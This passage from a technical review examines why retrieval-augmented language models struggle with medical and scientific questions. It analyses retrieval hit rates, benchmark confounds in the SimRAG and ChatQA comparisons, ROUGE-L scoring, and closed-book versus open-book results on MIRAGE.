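# Why retrieval-augmented language models fail to use specialist knowledge in medicine and science

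## How retrieval-augmented models work and what changes in a specialist field

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model receives a question along with passages fetched from a collection of documents. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under that name. Without passages, a model has only its parametric knowledge, meaning whatever it can state from its trained weights. That knowledge stops at the end of training and is thin on rare subjects, and models tend to fill the gaps with plausible mistakes. Passages from a current collection can fill some of those gaps, and they give the user something to check the answer against.

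A RAG system has two parts. The retriever ranks the passages in the collection and returns the top few. The reader, the language model, receives the question with those passages and writes the answer. Researchers call this open-book answering, while in closed-book answering the model receives only the question.

Many reader models have had extra training in using retrieved passages, mostly on general material. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *SimRAG*, as others do, that these models struggle with specialist passages because the material differs from their training data. But a RAG system can get a medical question wrong for other reasons too.

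### One question, from collection to answer

The lead example in the *PubMedQA* test set (Jin, Dhingra and colleagues, 2019) is a technical question about whether taking statins, the common cholesterol-lowering drugs, before heart bypass surgery makes an irregular heartbeat less likely afterwards.

Software first splits the collection into passages and indexes them, before anyone asks a question. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Xiong, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces a toolkit called MedRAG. Its largest medical collection holds 23.9 million abstracts from PubMed, the search engine for biomedical papers, and each abstract is one passage.

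The retriever then scores passages against the question. A keyword retriever such as BM25 adds up a score for every word t that the question and the passage share:

IDF(t) · f · (k + 1) / (f + k · (1 − b + b · L / Lavg))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and Lavg the average length, and k and b are settings. IDF(t) is larger for rarer words, so "fibrillation" counts for much more than "after". Repeating a word helps less each time, and long passages get a discount. A dense retriever works differently. One neural network turns the question into a list of numbers, another does the same for each passage, and the score is the dot product of the two lists:

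s(q, c) = E(q) · E(c)

A passage can score well this way without sharing a word with the question, provided that training has placed the two meanings close together.

MedRAG can merge the rankings of up to four retrievers, and by default it passes 32 passages to the language model. Retrieval is fairly easy for the statin question because the question is the title of the paper that answers it. Xiong and colleagues found that the right abstract ranked first for 79.6% of the PubMedQA questions.

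MedRAG places all the passages in front of the question and prompts the reader to reason step by step. Some other systems run the reader once per passage and combine the results. Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, write this version as a weighted sum, where x is the question, y the answer and d a passage:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, d) · P(d | x)

Passages that the retriever scored higher get more say in the answer.

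If retrieval has worked, the reader now has the right abstract. It describes a hospital's bypass patients between 2004 and 2007, and reports an irregular heartbeat in 16% of those on statins and 33% of the others. The reader has to find that comparison, work out which group had the lower rate, and give a one-word answer, "yes". In the original version of the task, Jin and colleagues withhold the abstract's concluding sentence, so the reader has to infer the answer from the numbers. A system that fetches whole abstracts from PubMed will presumably get the conclusion as well, which makes the reader's job easier.

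That "yes" is also only one paper's conclusion. *The Role of Statins in the Management of Patients*, a 2018 review, cites pooled trials in which statins cut the risk by more than half, but also a trial of 1,922 patients in which the statin rosuvastatin made no difference. *Comparative Effects of Different Statin Regimens on Postoperative Outcomes*, from 2026, still lists findings on both sides. A model that drew on this wider literature could reasonably answer "maybe" and be marked wrong.

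### General retrieval tuning

An ordinary language model can work from passages without special preparation, but it has had little training in doing so. General retrieval tuning provides that training by fine-tuning a reader on general-domain questions paired with passages. Three systems from 2023 and 2024 show the main variants. Their base models are now old, but researchers still compare new methods with these systems, as *Bridging the Long-Tail Gap* (2026) does with Self-RAG.

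Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *RA-DIT*, fetched several passages for each training question and made a separate training example from each one, with the passage in front and the correct answer as the target. The training minimises

− Σ log p(answer | passage + question)

over all these examples. Some of the passages are useless, and the target stays the same, so the reader also gets practice in ignoring a bad passage and falling back on what it knows. A second step adjusts the retriever to favour passages that raise the reader's chance of a correct answer. On Natural Questions, a general-knowledge test, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 5.2 closed-book, 28.8 with passages but no tuning, and 35.2 after both steps.

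In *ChatQA*, Liu, Ping and colleagues (2024) trained a model in two stages. They first trained it to follow instructions, using 128,000 examples, and then to answer questions that came with a document, using data that included 7,000 human-written dialogues about web pages. For another 1,500 turns, they deleted the part of the document that held the answer and trained the model to reply that it could not find one. That reply is sensible for an assistant that works from someone's files, but it earns no marks on a multiple-choice exam, where a guess might.

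In *Self-RAG*, Asai, Wu and colleagues (2023) added special markers to the reader model's vocabulary. The reader uses them to signal whether it needs passages, whether a passage is relevant, whether the passage supports the sentence just written, and how useful the answer is. They trained a smaller "critic" model to imitate sample judgements from GPT-4, then used it to annotate 150,000 training examples for the reader. In use, the reader drafts a continuation from each passage and keeps the one with the best combined score.

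Some of this "general" training data is biomedical. The RA-DIT mix includes 1,000 questions from PubMedQA, far fewer than the 130,319 from one Wikipedia-based set, but enough that medical tests of the model don't cleanly measure the effect of general training alone.

### What shifts in medicine and science

Domain shift is a difference between the questions, passages or answer formats a system was trained on and those it handles in use. In a specialist field, several of these can change at once, and the changes affect different parts of the system.

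Vocabulary mostly affects the retriever. In their survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the example of "cancer" and "neoplasm", synonyms that a keyword match cannot connect. A passage about COVID-19 may also answer a question about infectious disease. A dense retriever can handle both cases if it has learned how the terms are related, but one trained on general text may not have. They also find that keyword retrieval remains competitive in biomedicine, where exact terms often matter.

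What a reader model has to do depends on how the passages are written. Jin, Dhingra and colleagues examined 200 PubMedQA examples and found that 96.5% required reasoning about quantities. In 21%, the abstract gave numbers without interpreting them in words, such as a death rate for younger patients and another for older ones. A reader model trained only on text where the answer is a phrase to copy has not been trained to interpret such numbers.

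Some types of question can be hard for both the retriever and the reader. *What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) includes a question about a young man with painful urination. The question mentions his insulin pump, his mother's arthritis and a trip to Cancun before the urine tests that point to chlamydia. The relevant textbook passage describes signs of infection and doesn't mention pumps or Cancun. A retriever that matches the whole question could easily return passages about the wrong details, and a reader that does get the right passage still has to connect it to the patient.

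The answer format also changes. More than half of the PubMed paper titles that are questions can be answered yes, no or maybe, compared with about 1% of the questions in Natural Questions. Medical exams use multiple choice, where a wrong option may be nearly right.

The reader may know more or less about a specialist field than about general topics. In 2020, the best system that Jin, Pan and colleagues tried reached only 36.7% on US medical licensing questions. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean of 78.4% on the same question set across 61 models, some of them very small, and describes basic medical recall as something frontier models have largely mastered. A current model may therefore not need a retrieved passage for a textbook fact, but it is more likely to need one for the result of a single small surgical study.

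Finally, the hit rate is the share of questions for which the retrieved passages contain the needed evidence. It depends on the collection and the retriever, and the reader cannot change it. Two doctors checked 100 of the US licensing questions and found enough evidence in the accompanying textbooks for 88, so even a perfect retriever could not have found enough for the other 12. If the hit rate is lower in medicine than in general trivia, accuracy can fall even when the reader handles medical prose well.

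### Three faults

These shifts can end in three different faults.

The first possibility is that the needed evidence is not retrieved and so never reaches the reader. This happens when the collection lacks the passage or the retriever ranks it too low. *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018), a study of school science questions, found that simple retrieval returned irrelevant sentences even though the collection often held text that would have supported the answer.

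Evidence is present but unused when the reader model receives the right abstract and still answers incorrectly. The model may have misread the numbers, overlooked the abstract among 31 other passages, or relied on incorrect information it had already learned. Claims that general training fails to carry over to specialist passages are mainly about this fault.

The remaining fault is trusting unhelpful passages, where the retrieved passages do not contain the answer but the reader follows them anyway and does worse than it would have alone. In a possible example from Asai and colleagues, ChatGPT's accuracy on PubHealth, a set of public-health claims to verify, fell from 70.1% closed-book to 54.7% with retrieved passages. The scores do not measure how many of those passages held useful evidence, so the model's failure to use such evidence could account for part of the drop. ChatGPT's accuracy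 also fell from 74.3% to 65.7% on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge set, which suggests that the problem is not limited to medicine.

A remedy for one of the two reader faults can worsen the other. Context reliance is how closely an answer follows the supplied passages rather than the model's parametric knowledge. Training that raises it across the board should help a reader that fails to use good evidence, but harm one that already relies too heavily on the passages it is given.

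### How the faults add up

A little arithmetic shows how much each fault costs. Let h be the hit rate, a1 the reader's accuracy when the evidence is among the passages, and a0 its accuracy when it is not. Every question falls into one group or the other, so overall accuracy is

A = h·a1 + (1 − h)·a0

Evidence not retrieved shows up as a low h, and evidence present but unused as a low a1. Misplaced trust pulls down a0.

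Retrieval is worth having only if A is higher than the closed-book accuracy, c. Setting the two equal gives h·(a1 − a0) = c − a0, and so the break-even hit rate is

h* = (c − a0) / (a1 − a0)

This assumes that a1 is larger than a0 and that c lies between them. Passages help at any hit rate if c is below a0, and at no hit rate if c is above a1.

A hypothetical reader scores 0.60 closed-book, 0.85 with passages that contain the evidence and 0.45 with passages that lack it. Its break-even hit rate is 0.15 / 0.40, or 0.375. In a field where the retriever succeeds for 85% of questions, this reader scores 0.79. In a field where the retriever succeeds for 30%, it scores 0.57, slightly worse than with no passages at all. Someone who saw only these two scores might conclude that the reader cannot understand the second field, although only the retriever's hit rate differs. A reader that knows more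 already needs a higher hit rate to benefit from retrieval. If the closed-book score were 0.80 and the other two scores were unchanged, the break-even hit rate would be 0.875.

Xiong and colleagues report real results that follow the same pattern. GPT-3.5 answered 36.0% of the PubMedQA questions correctly closed-book. With PubMed as the collection, it scored between 54.8% and 69.0%, depending on the retriever. With textbooks, Wikipedia or a set of clinical reference articles, none of which would hold the particular papers, it scored between 22.2% and 31.0%. If 0.31 is a fair proxy for a0, the break-even hit rate is below 0.14, which retrieval from PubMed easily exceeds. Answering "yes" every time would score 55.2%, so the closed-book figure probably reflects how the model handled the three-way format as well as what it knew.

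The identity is exact, but a1 and a0 are not fixed properties of a reader, and both may change with the mix of questions. Retrievers tend to succeed on easier or better-known subjects, where the reader was more likely to be right anyway. Suppose that the hit rate is one half and the reader's closed-book accuracy is 0.80 on the questions with a hit and 0.40 on the rest, which averages to 0.60. An a0 of 0.45 now looks like harm when set against the average, yet on those particular questions the passages helped by five points. The fair comparison splits the closed-book score in the same way, into c1 and c0:

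A − c = h·(a1 − c1) + (1 − h)·(a0 − c0)

To use it, an experimenter needs closed-book and open-book answers to the same questions, and a record of which retrievals succeeded.

### The test sets

Most of the research relies on the same few sets of questions. Two of them come from the research literature:

- PubMedQA has 1,000 expert-labelled questions, each tied to one paper, with the answer yes, no or maybe. Xiong and colleagues remove the abstract in MIRAGE, their collection of five medical test sets, so that the system has to find it. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) still uses that version.
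- BioASQ consists of questions by biomedical experts, and Krithara, Nentidis and colleagues (2023), in *BioASQ-QA*, describe the reference answers, documents and snippets that come with them. According to *BioASQ Synergy*, the experts write about 500 new ones a year. MIRAGE takes 618 with yes or no answers.

The others test knowledge in the manner of an exam:

- MedQA draws on medical licensing exams, and its US part has 12,723 questions, many of which describe a patient.
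- MedMCQA, by Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu (2022), holds more than 194,000 questions from Indian medical entrance exams in 21 subjects.
- MMLU, from Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, covers 57 subjects in multiple-choice form; medical studies use 1,089 of its questions, and Xu and colleagues use 14 of its scientific subjects.
- ARC-Challenge contains grade-school science questions that Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018), in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, kept because a simple retrieval program and a word-association program both got them wrong.
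- SciQ has 13,700 science exam questions that Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017), in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*, collected from paid online workers; Xu and colleagues drop the options and ask for a short phrase.
- CS-Bench covers computer science and includes fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions, which GPT-4 grades.

The two kinds of question differ in what they need from retrieval and in how directly researchers can measure it. A system can do little better than guess at a question about a particular paper unless it retrieves that paper, which usually states the answer. An exam question tests knowledge that appears in many books and that a large model may already have, and a single passage may not be enough to answer it. PubMedQA and BioASQ identify the supporting documents, so researchers can count how often a system retrieves them. The medical exam sets in MIRAGE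 have no such labels, so Xiong and colleagues could report accuracy on them but not whether the retrieved passages contained the evidence.

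## Benchmark comparisons between differently trained models

Much of the evidence that general retrieval tuning transfers poorly to specialist passages comes from benchmarks. In *SimRAG* (2024; NAACL 2025), Xu and colleagues compared about twenty language models on 11 medical, scientific and computing test sets, giving every model retrieved passages. Two small models with general retrieval tuning scored below an ordinary chat model. Xu and colleagues attribute this to domain shift, arguing that such models "struggle to integrate the retrieved domain-specific knowledge accurately".

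SimRAG proposes a training method of the same name to fix the problem. The method has a general stage and a specialist stage, and the paper reports scores after each. Those scores are better evidence about the cause of the problem than the ranking of finished models.

### How SimRAG trains a reader

Stage I uses only general data. Xu and colleagues start from a model that already follows instructions, either Meta's Llama3-8B-Instruct or Google's larger Gemma2-27B-it. About 18% of the training mix is instruction-following examples, and 38% is questions with an accompanying passage, from sets such as Natural Questions. The other 44% prepares the model for the next stage. In some of these examples, the model reads a passage and lists phrases that could be answers to a question. In others, it receives a passage and an answer and writes the question.

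In Stage II the model makes its own training data from unlabelled specialist text, which is a form of self-training. For medicine the text comes from textbooks, Wikipedia and PubMed. The model first proposes an answer a from a passage d, then writes a question q to fit it:

a ~ p(· | d), then q ~ p(· | a, d)

Choosing the answer before writing the question gives every question a label without help from a human or a stronger model. One sample passage reports that cognitive behavioural therapy reduced depression, anxiety and obsessive-compulsive symptoms in autistic adults. After Stage I, the model selected "anxiety" as the answer and generated a question about one disorder that the therapy can help with. Without Stage I, Llama3-8B-Instruct generated a long, tangled question from the same passage that wrongly implied the research was about children. The Stage I question is clearly better, though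 a reader could answer it without the passage, and "depression" would be just as correct.

The generated questions come in three formats. Short-answer questions follow the two steps above. Multiple-choice questions add other candidate answers from the collection as wrong options. For claim verification, the model skips the answer step and writes a statement that the passage supports or refutes. The Llama version was trained on 150,000 short-answer questions, 50,000 multiple-choice questions and 100,000 claims, and the Gemma version on 90,000 items in the same proportions.

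Before training, a round-trip filter removes weak items. A retriever called Dragon searches the collection with the generated question, and the item is kept only if the search returns its evidence. Xu and colleagues describe this test in two ways. In one description, the original passage must be among the top results, while in the other, the answer only has to appear in them. The second version is looser because a word like "anxiety" appears in many medical passages. It also makes little sense for a claim, whose label is just "supported" or "refuted".

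The model then trains on the remaining questions along with the passages the retriever returned for them. Only 52.5% of the Stage II mix is this specialist material. The rest is more general data, so the domain stage also continues the model's general training.

### The scores

Xu and colleagues' medical tests were the five sets in MIRAGE plus LiveQA (100 consumer health questions) and MedicationQA (674). The science average covers ARC-Challenge, SciQ and 14 MMLU subjects, and the computer-science score comes from CS-Bench. All scores in this table are with retrieval.

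| Reader | Extra training | Medicine | Science | Computer science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RAG 13B | general retrieval tuning | 52.33 | 57.89 | 34.56 |
| ChatQA-1.5 8B | general retrieval tuning | 54.15 | 55.76 | 39.11 |
| ChatQA-1.5 70B | general retrieval tuning | 64.40 | 74.89 | 53.07 |
| PMC-Llama 13B | medical text | 48.10 | – | – |
| MedLlama3 8B | medical instructions | 59.31 | – | – |
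| SciTulu 70B | scientific instructions | – | 53.77 | 46.87 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | none | 58.34 | 60.23 | 50.80 |
| SimRAG 8B, Stage I only | general | 64.30 | 75.44 | 56.55 |
| SimRAG 8B | general, then specialist | 66.04 | 76.96 | 57.63 |
| Gemma2-27B-it | none | 59.40 | 76.28 | 58.08 |
| SimRAG 27B, Stage I only | general | 62.33 | 79.08 | 59.36 |
| SimRAG 27B | general, then specialist | 65.17 | 81.64 | 60.96 |

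SimRAG's reported gains of "1.2%–8.6%" are relative improvements over the best competitor of roughly similar size, not percentage points. In medicine, the smaller SimRAG model's 8% gain is 4.9 points over a reader trained on questions written by GPT-4. SimRAG 27B's 1.2% gain is 0.8 points over ChatQA-1.5 70B. That model, its strongest competitor in medicine, is a general-purpose RAG model, the type that is supposed to suffer from domain shift.

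These systems are from 2023 and 2024, and their absolute scores are outdated. SimRAG 8B scored 62.92% on MedQA, well below the average that Warner and colleagues found for the models they tested in 2026. The comparisons are still as informative about the older models, but a weakness in an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 may well be absent from current systems.

Medical training did not guarantee a good score either. PMC-Llama finished second to last among the medical models with a full set of scores, and BioMistral 7B, another medical model, averaged 48.11. Xu and colleagues attribute this to a lack of training in using retrieved passages. *MRAG* (2026), a biomedical benchmark, provides some independent support. On its multiple-choice questions, the medical model Meditron beat the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B without retrieval but lost to it with retrieval. However, Meditron dates from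 2023 and Qwen2.5 is much newer, so the difference in training data is only one of several possible reasons for this result.

### How much of the gain comes from general training

Stage I of SimRAG, the general retrieval tuning, raised the Llama model's score in medicine from 58.34 to 64.30, a gain of about 6.0 points. That is more than we would expect if general retrieval tuning failed in medicine. The specialist stage added another 1.7 points, so on a first reading, more than three-quarters of SimRAG's improvement in medicine came from Stage I. In science, Stage I added 15.2 points and the specialist stage 1.5. In computer science, the gains were 5.8 and 1.1.

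The larger model, Gemma, split its gains in medicine almost evenly between the two stages, with 2.9 points from Stage I and 2.8 from Stage II. Two benchmarks together account for about two-thirds of the Stage II gain: PubMedQA, where the score rose from 66.0 to 73.6, and MedMCQA, where it rose from 58.7 to 64.2. Gemma had a lot of room to improve on PubMedQA, because without extra training it scored only 56.2, barely better than answering "yes" every time. Xu and colleagues also trained the two models differently. They updated Gemma with LoRA, which needs less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, and gave it fewer synthetic questions. The difference in how the two models' gains split between stages could come from the base model or from the training.

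Xu and colleagues ran one more version of the Llama model, with Stage II but no Stage I. It scored 61.87. That makes it possible to work out each stage's contribution in both orders:

- The general stage adds 6.0 points to the untuned model, and 4.2 to a model that has the specialist stage.
- The specialist stage adds 3.5 points to the untuned model, and 1.7 to a model that has the general stage.

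The gains from each stage alone add up to 9.5 points, but the two stages together gain only 7.7, so they evidently teach some of the same things. Averaging over the two orders credits general training with 5.1 points and the specialist stage with 2.6, a larger share for the specialist stage than in the first reading. The 2.6 is hard to interpret. It is inflated by the benefit of the general data in the Stage II mix, but a model that skipped Stage I had no practice in writing questions, and the synthetic data it produced was probably worse as a result, which would lower the figure.

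The other runs also suggest that the general data matters a great deal. Dropping the question-writing and answer-finding practice from Stage I lowered the final medical average to 62.96, and dropping the instruction-following data lowered it to 63.38. Both models went through the specialist stage but still did worse than the model trained only on the complete Stage I. Dropping the general questions with passages, the part closest to ordinary retrieval tuning, lowered the average by only 1.4 points.

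It is unclear whether the specialist stage's 1.7-point gain is real. On PubMedQA, the score rose from 78.0 to 80.0, a difference of ten questions out of 500, and Xiong and colleagues put the sampling error of a single score on that set at about two points. The overall gain is more convincing because scores rose on all seven sets. But Xu and colleagues give only one score per version, and repeating the training might have produced different results. When Varshney and Yadav (2026) rebuilt the method on a newer 4-billion-parameter model in *TriageRAG*, the specialist stage added nothing in medicine (63.67, against 63.96 after Stage I).

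Even if the 1.7-point gain is real, it could come from medical content, practice with the answer formats or simply more training. Xu and colleagues found that synthetic claims helped most on PubMedQA and BioASQ, which have yes-or-no answers, and synthetic multiple-choice questions helped most on the exams. This pattern looks partly like format practice. The comparison lacks a control model with a second training stage of the same length and in the same formats, but based on general text, so the effect of medical content cannot be isolated.

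Still, the Stage I result is some evidence against the strong version of the claim. General training improved medical answers with retrieval, and its largest gain in medicine, from 64.6 to 78.0, was on PubMedQA, where the answer depends most on a particular paper. Some of the gain could come from handling the three answer options better, for instance by choosing "maybe" less often, but the result would still be unexpected if general training did not carry over to medicine.

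### Where ChatQA loses its points

The original claim names ChatQA as its example. To show where ChatQA falls behind, this table compares ChatQA-1.5 8B with Llama3-8B-Instruct, using the scores that Xu and colleagues report.

| Test | Answer format | ChatQA-1.5 8B | Llama3-8B-Instruct | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | short phrase | 60.6 | 42.5 | +18.1 |
| LiveQA | free text | 39.3 | 34.1 | +5.2 |
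| MedicationQA | free text | 39.9 | 37.2 | +2.7 |
| PubMedQA | yes/no/maybe | 66.4 | 64.6 | +1.8 |
| BioASQ | yes/no | 82.7 | 88.5 | −5.8 |
| MMLU, medical | multiple choice | 61.4 | 69.8 | −8.4 |
| MedMCQA | multiple choice | 47.0 | 58.9 | −11.9 |
| MMLU, science | multiple choice | 54.5 | 67.2 | −12.7 |
| MedQA | multiple choice | 42.4 | 55.3 | −12.9 |
| ARC-Challenge | multiple choice | 52.2 | 71.1 | −18.9 |

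ChatQA is ahead on every test that requires a written phrase or passage, and behind on every multiple-choice test. Its worst result is on ARC-Challenge, whose grade-school questions are the least specialised content in the table. Its slight lead on PubMedQA is smaller than the sampling error. Self-RAG, an older model, scored 71.2 on PubMedQA, 6.6 points above Llama3-8B-Instruct. If these models had trouble reading specialist passages, it should have been most obvious on PubMedQA.

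The 14 "scientific" MMLU subjects include history and geography, which provide an accidental control. ChatQA trailed by 17.4 points in college biology, 17.3 in high-school world history and 17.7 in high-school geography, but by only 4.2 in virology, which is surely more specialised. A shift into scientific prose therefore cannot explain the loss in world history.

A simpler reason may be the training data. Liu and colleagues tuned ChatQA for conversation about documents, and the question sets in its second stage mostly call for short answers. SimRAG's Stage I includes 6,000 multiple-choice questions with an instruction to reply with only a capital letter, and Xu and colleagues use the same instruction in the tests. Stage II adds another 50,000 examples with that wording. Some of the Stage I questions come from OpenbookQA, a set of elementary science questions, so the "general" stage is not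 entirely separate from the science tests either.

Refusals may also lower ChatQA's exam scores. The model is trained to say when a document lacks the answer, which is a handicap on exams, and the standard prompt in NVIDIA's documentation page, *Llama3 ChatQA 1.5 8B*, reinforces this behavior. A correct response that the evidence is missing would look like a failure to use specialist knowledge. The published scores do not separate refusals from wrong answers, so the size of the effect is unknown.

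Format does not explain all the differences in scores. GPT-4 graded answers to the open-ended questions in CS-Bench, where ChatQA scored 29.8 and Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 44.1. GPT-4 may have marked down short answers, or ChatQA's answers may have been worse. Other models also have trouble with format. SciTulu 70B scored 71.8% on the science subjects in MMLU but only 52.8% on grade-school ARC-Challenge, one point less than SciTulu 7B. The larger model is unlikely to have known less grade-school science than the smaller one.

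### Scoring free-text answers

Two of the seven medical scores are not accuracies. For LiveQA and MedicationQA, Xu and colleagues use ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer, in the same order. If LCS is the length of the longest word sequence that appears in both, allowing gaps, then a common form of the score is

P = LCS / length of answer, R = LCS / length of reference, ROUGE-L = 2PR / (P + R)

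Suppose the reference is "take the tablet with food". The answer "do not take the tablet with food" is dangerously wrong, but it contains all five reference words in order, so its precision is 5/7, its recall is 1 and its score is 0.83. The correct answer "swallow it during a meal" scores zero because it shares no words with the reference.

Averaging accuracy and ROUGE scores together affects the ranking. The comparison's MedLlama3 is John Snow Labs' *JSL-MedLlama-3-8B-v2.0*, a version of Llama 3 8B with additional medical fine-tuning. It averages 71.5 on the five accuracy tests, four points more than Llama3-8B-Instruct, and 28.9 on the two ROUGE tests, almost seven points less. These differences nearly cancel in the published average, so medical training seems to add only one point. ROUGE-L does not measure medical competence here. BioMistral's ROUGE-L score on LiveQA was 43.1, higher than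 GPT-3.5's and almost level with GPT-4's, although it got only 32.5% on MedQA.

The average also gives each test set equal weight. The 100 questions in LiveQA count for as much as the 4,183 in MedMCQA.

### Different starting points and different passages

Llama3-8B-Instruct has had no special retrieval tuning, but calling it "untuned" is misleading, because Meta used over 10 million human-annotated examples to fine-tune its instruction-following models. According to Hugging Face's *Welcome Llama 3*, that process combined imitation of good answers with several methods of learning from preferences between answers. NVIDIA built ChatQA-1.5 from the Llama 3 base model, which has none of this training, and the ChatQA recipe adds far fewer instruction examples. The difference between the two models' scores therefore reflects their whole training programmes, not the effect of adding retrieval tuning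 to a chat model.

SimRAG starts from the Instruct version. Its Stage I training uses 60,000 of ChatQA's instruction examples and seven of its question sets, including SQuAD and NarrativeQA. Yet the Stage I model scores ten points higher than ChatQA in medicine. Neither model has had a specialist training stage, so domain shift is unlikely to explain the gap. The better starting model, the multiple-choice training and the matching prompts are more plausible explanations.

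Self-RAG is at a further disadvantage because it starts from Llama 2. In Meta's tests of the base models without retrieval, Llama 3 8B scored 66.6 on MMLU, while the larger Llama 2 13B scored 53.8. That 12.8-point difference is most of the 15.9 points by which Self-RAG trails Llama3-8B-Instruct on the medical part of MMLU. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (2026), a study of biomedical RAG, calls model scale "a critical confound" in medical benchmarks. In this comparison, the age of the base model matters at least as much as its size.

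The prompt format may also have lowered Self-RAG's scores. Asai and colleagues designed the model to draft from one passage at a time, but the prompt that Xu and colleagues give for their tests puts ten passages together before the question. If Self-RAG received that prompt, the test differed from the model's training in a way unrelated to medicine.

Some of the models did not read the same passages. Xu and colleagues supplied ten passages per question in their own medical runs, from a combination of retrievers. But their multiple-choice scores for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PMC-Llama and Meditron match, to the second decimal, those of Xiong and colleagues, whose runs used the MedRAG defaults of 32 passages and step-by-step reasoning. PMC-Llama can take in only 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time. Passages in the MedRAG collection average 221 tokens, so at most nine would fit, with no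 room left for the question. PMC-Llama's low score is therefore little indication of how well a medical model uses evidence.

The ChatQA scores on the same five tests are identical to those in *RankRAG* (Yu, Ping and colleagues, 2024), which used a single biomedical retriever, MedCPT. Changing the retriever can affect scores a lot. When Xu and colleagues switched Llama3-8B-Instruct to the Dragon retriever, its PubMedQA score fell from 64.6 to 57.0 and its BioASQ score fell from 88.5 to 81.6, a bigger drop than ChatQA's deficit on BioASQ. SimRAG 8B lost less than half a point on each test after the same switch, which suggests that its training made it less sensitive to the choice of passages.

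Yu and colleagues used the same benchmark and drew the opposite conclusion about general training. Their reader, RankRAG, is trained both to judge whether passages are relevant and to answer from them, and it has no biomedical fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 63.95 on the five MIRAGE tests, against 60.18 for the much larger medical model Meditron 70B. The 70-billion-parameter version reached 78.06, close to GPT-4's 79.97. They concluded that RankRAG can adapt to new fields "without extra post-training". Their ranking has the same weaknesses, since RankRAG was built on a newer base model than Meditron.

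Across the two papers, three Llama 3 readers with 8 billion parameters and only general tuning averaged 60.0 (ChatQA), 64.0 (RankRAG) and 73.8 (SimRAG after Stage I) on those five tests. The gap of almost 14 points reflects both the choice of general tuning recipe and differences in testing. It is far larger than the 1.8 points that SimRAG's specialist stage then added.

### Why a ranking cannot isolate domain shift

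Domain shift makes a specific prediction, which is that retrieval tuning should help less on specialist questions than on general ones. To check it, one needs four scores, from a model before tuning (B) and the same model after it (T), in both kinds of field:

D = [T(specialist) − B(specialist)] − [T(general) − B(general)]

A negative D means that some of the benefit did not carry over. A ranking of finished models on specialist tests provides at most the first bracketed term, and only if tuning is the sole difference between the two models.

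Yu and colleagues report averages on nine general tasks of 49.6 for ChatQA and 40.8 for Llama3-8B-Instruct, a lead of 8.8 points for ChatQA. In medicine, ChatQA trails by 4.2 points. D, the medical difference minus the general one, is therefore −13, which is probably the best support these comparisons can offer for Xu and colleagues' claim. But none of the nine general tasks is multiple choice. Eight require a phrase or a conversational reply, and the ninth, FEVER, requires a judgment of whether a claim is true. The answer format therefore changes along with the field, and ChatQA's lead on SciQ shows that it can keep its advantage on science questions when the format suits it.

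Comparing only yes-or-no tests removes most of that problem. ChatQA leads by 2.0 points on FEVER and trails by 5.8 on BioASQ, so D is −7.8, still in the direction expected from domain shift. But changing the retriever changed Llama3-8B-Instruct's BioASQ score by about as much, and the two models' BioASQ scores come from different retrieval set-ups.

Even a clean negative D would not show that the reader uses medical evidence poorly, because a low hit rate reduces the benefit of tuning as well as overall accuracy. If tuning adds ten points when the evidence is among the passages and nothing otherwise, the average gain is 8.5 points at a hit rate of 85% and 3 points at a hit rate of 30%. D is then 3 − 8.5 = −5.5, even though the reader uses medical evidence as well as any other.

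The comparison of models before and after SimRAG's Stage I training comes closest to a fair test, because both versions use the same base model and the same retrieval. Stage I raised scores in medicine by 6.0 points. Xu and colleagues did not test the two versions on general questions, so we can't tell how much of the benefit carried over to medicine. It would be half if Stage I raised general scores by 12 points, and all of it if the general gain was also 6.

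## Tests of the same model with and without retrieval

Many of these difficulties disappear when researchers ask one model the same questions twice, once without retrieved passages (closed-book) and once with them (open-book). The base model and its training are the same both times, so any real change in the score comes from the passages or from the longer prompt.

### The first systematic comparison

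Xiong and colleagues ran this test on six models in 2024, using the five medical test sets in MIRAGE. They gave the models no worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning in both runs. The retriever searched with the question but not the answer options, because people with real medical questions don't have a list of options.

The largest reported improvement, 18%, is a relative figure for GPT-3.5, whose average rose from 60.7 to 71.6, or 10.9 points. The table gives the change in points for each model when it received passages from the combined collection.

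| Reader | Three exam sets (mean) | PubMedQA | BioASQ | All five sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +2.3 | +31.4 | +16.0 | +10.9 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | −0.7 | +32.4 | +10.0 | +8.1 |
| GPT-4 | −2.2 | +31.0 | +8.3 | +6.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | −1.8 | +8.2 | +12.8 | +3.1 |
| Meditron 70B | +1.4 | +3.0 | +8.4 | +3.1 |
| PMC-Llama 13B | +0.1 | +0.2 | +2.1 | +0.5 |

Nearly all the benefit is on PubMedQA and BioASQ, the two sets of research questions. GPT-4 lost accuracy on all three exam sets, and five of the six models lost accuracy on MedQA. This is hard to see in the average because it gives each set equal weight, although the two research sets contain only 15% of the questions. If every question counts equally, GPT-4's gain shrinks from 6.5 points to 0.4, and GPT-3.5's from 10.9 to 5.5.

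Llama 2, Meditron and PMC-Llama cannot take in 32 passages of average length, so their small gains may result more from the length of the prompt than from how well they read medical text.

### Why questions about papers gain more

PubMedQA is the best case for retrieval, because the retriever often finds a relevant passage and models score low without retrieval. GPT-3.5 reached high accuracy with just one passage, and adding more lowered its accuracy.

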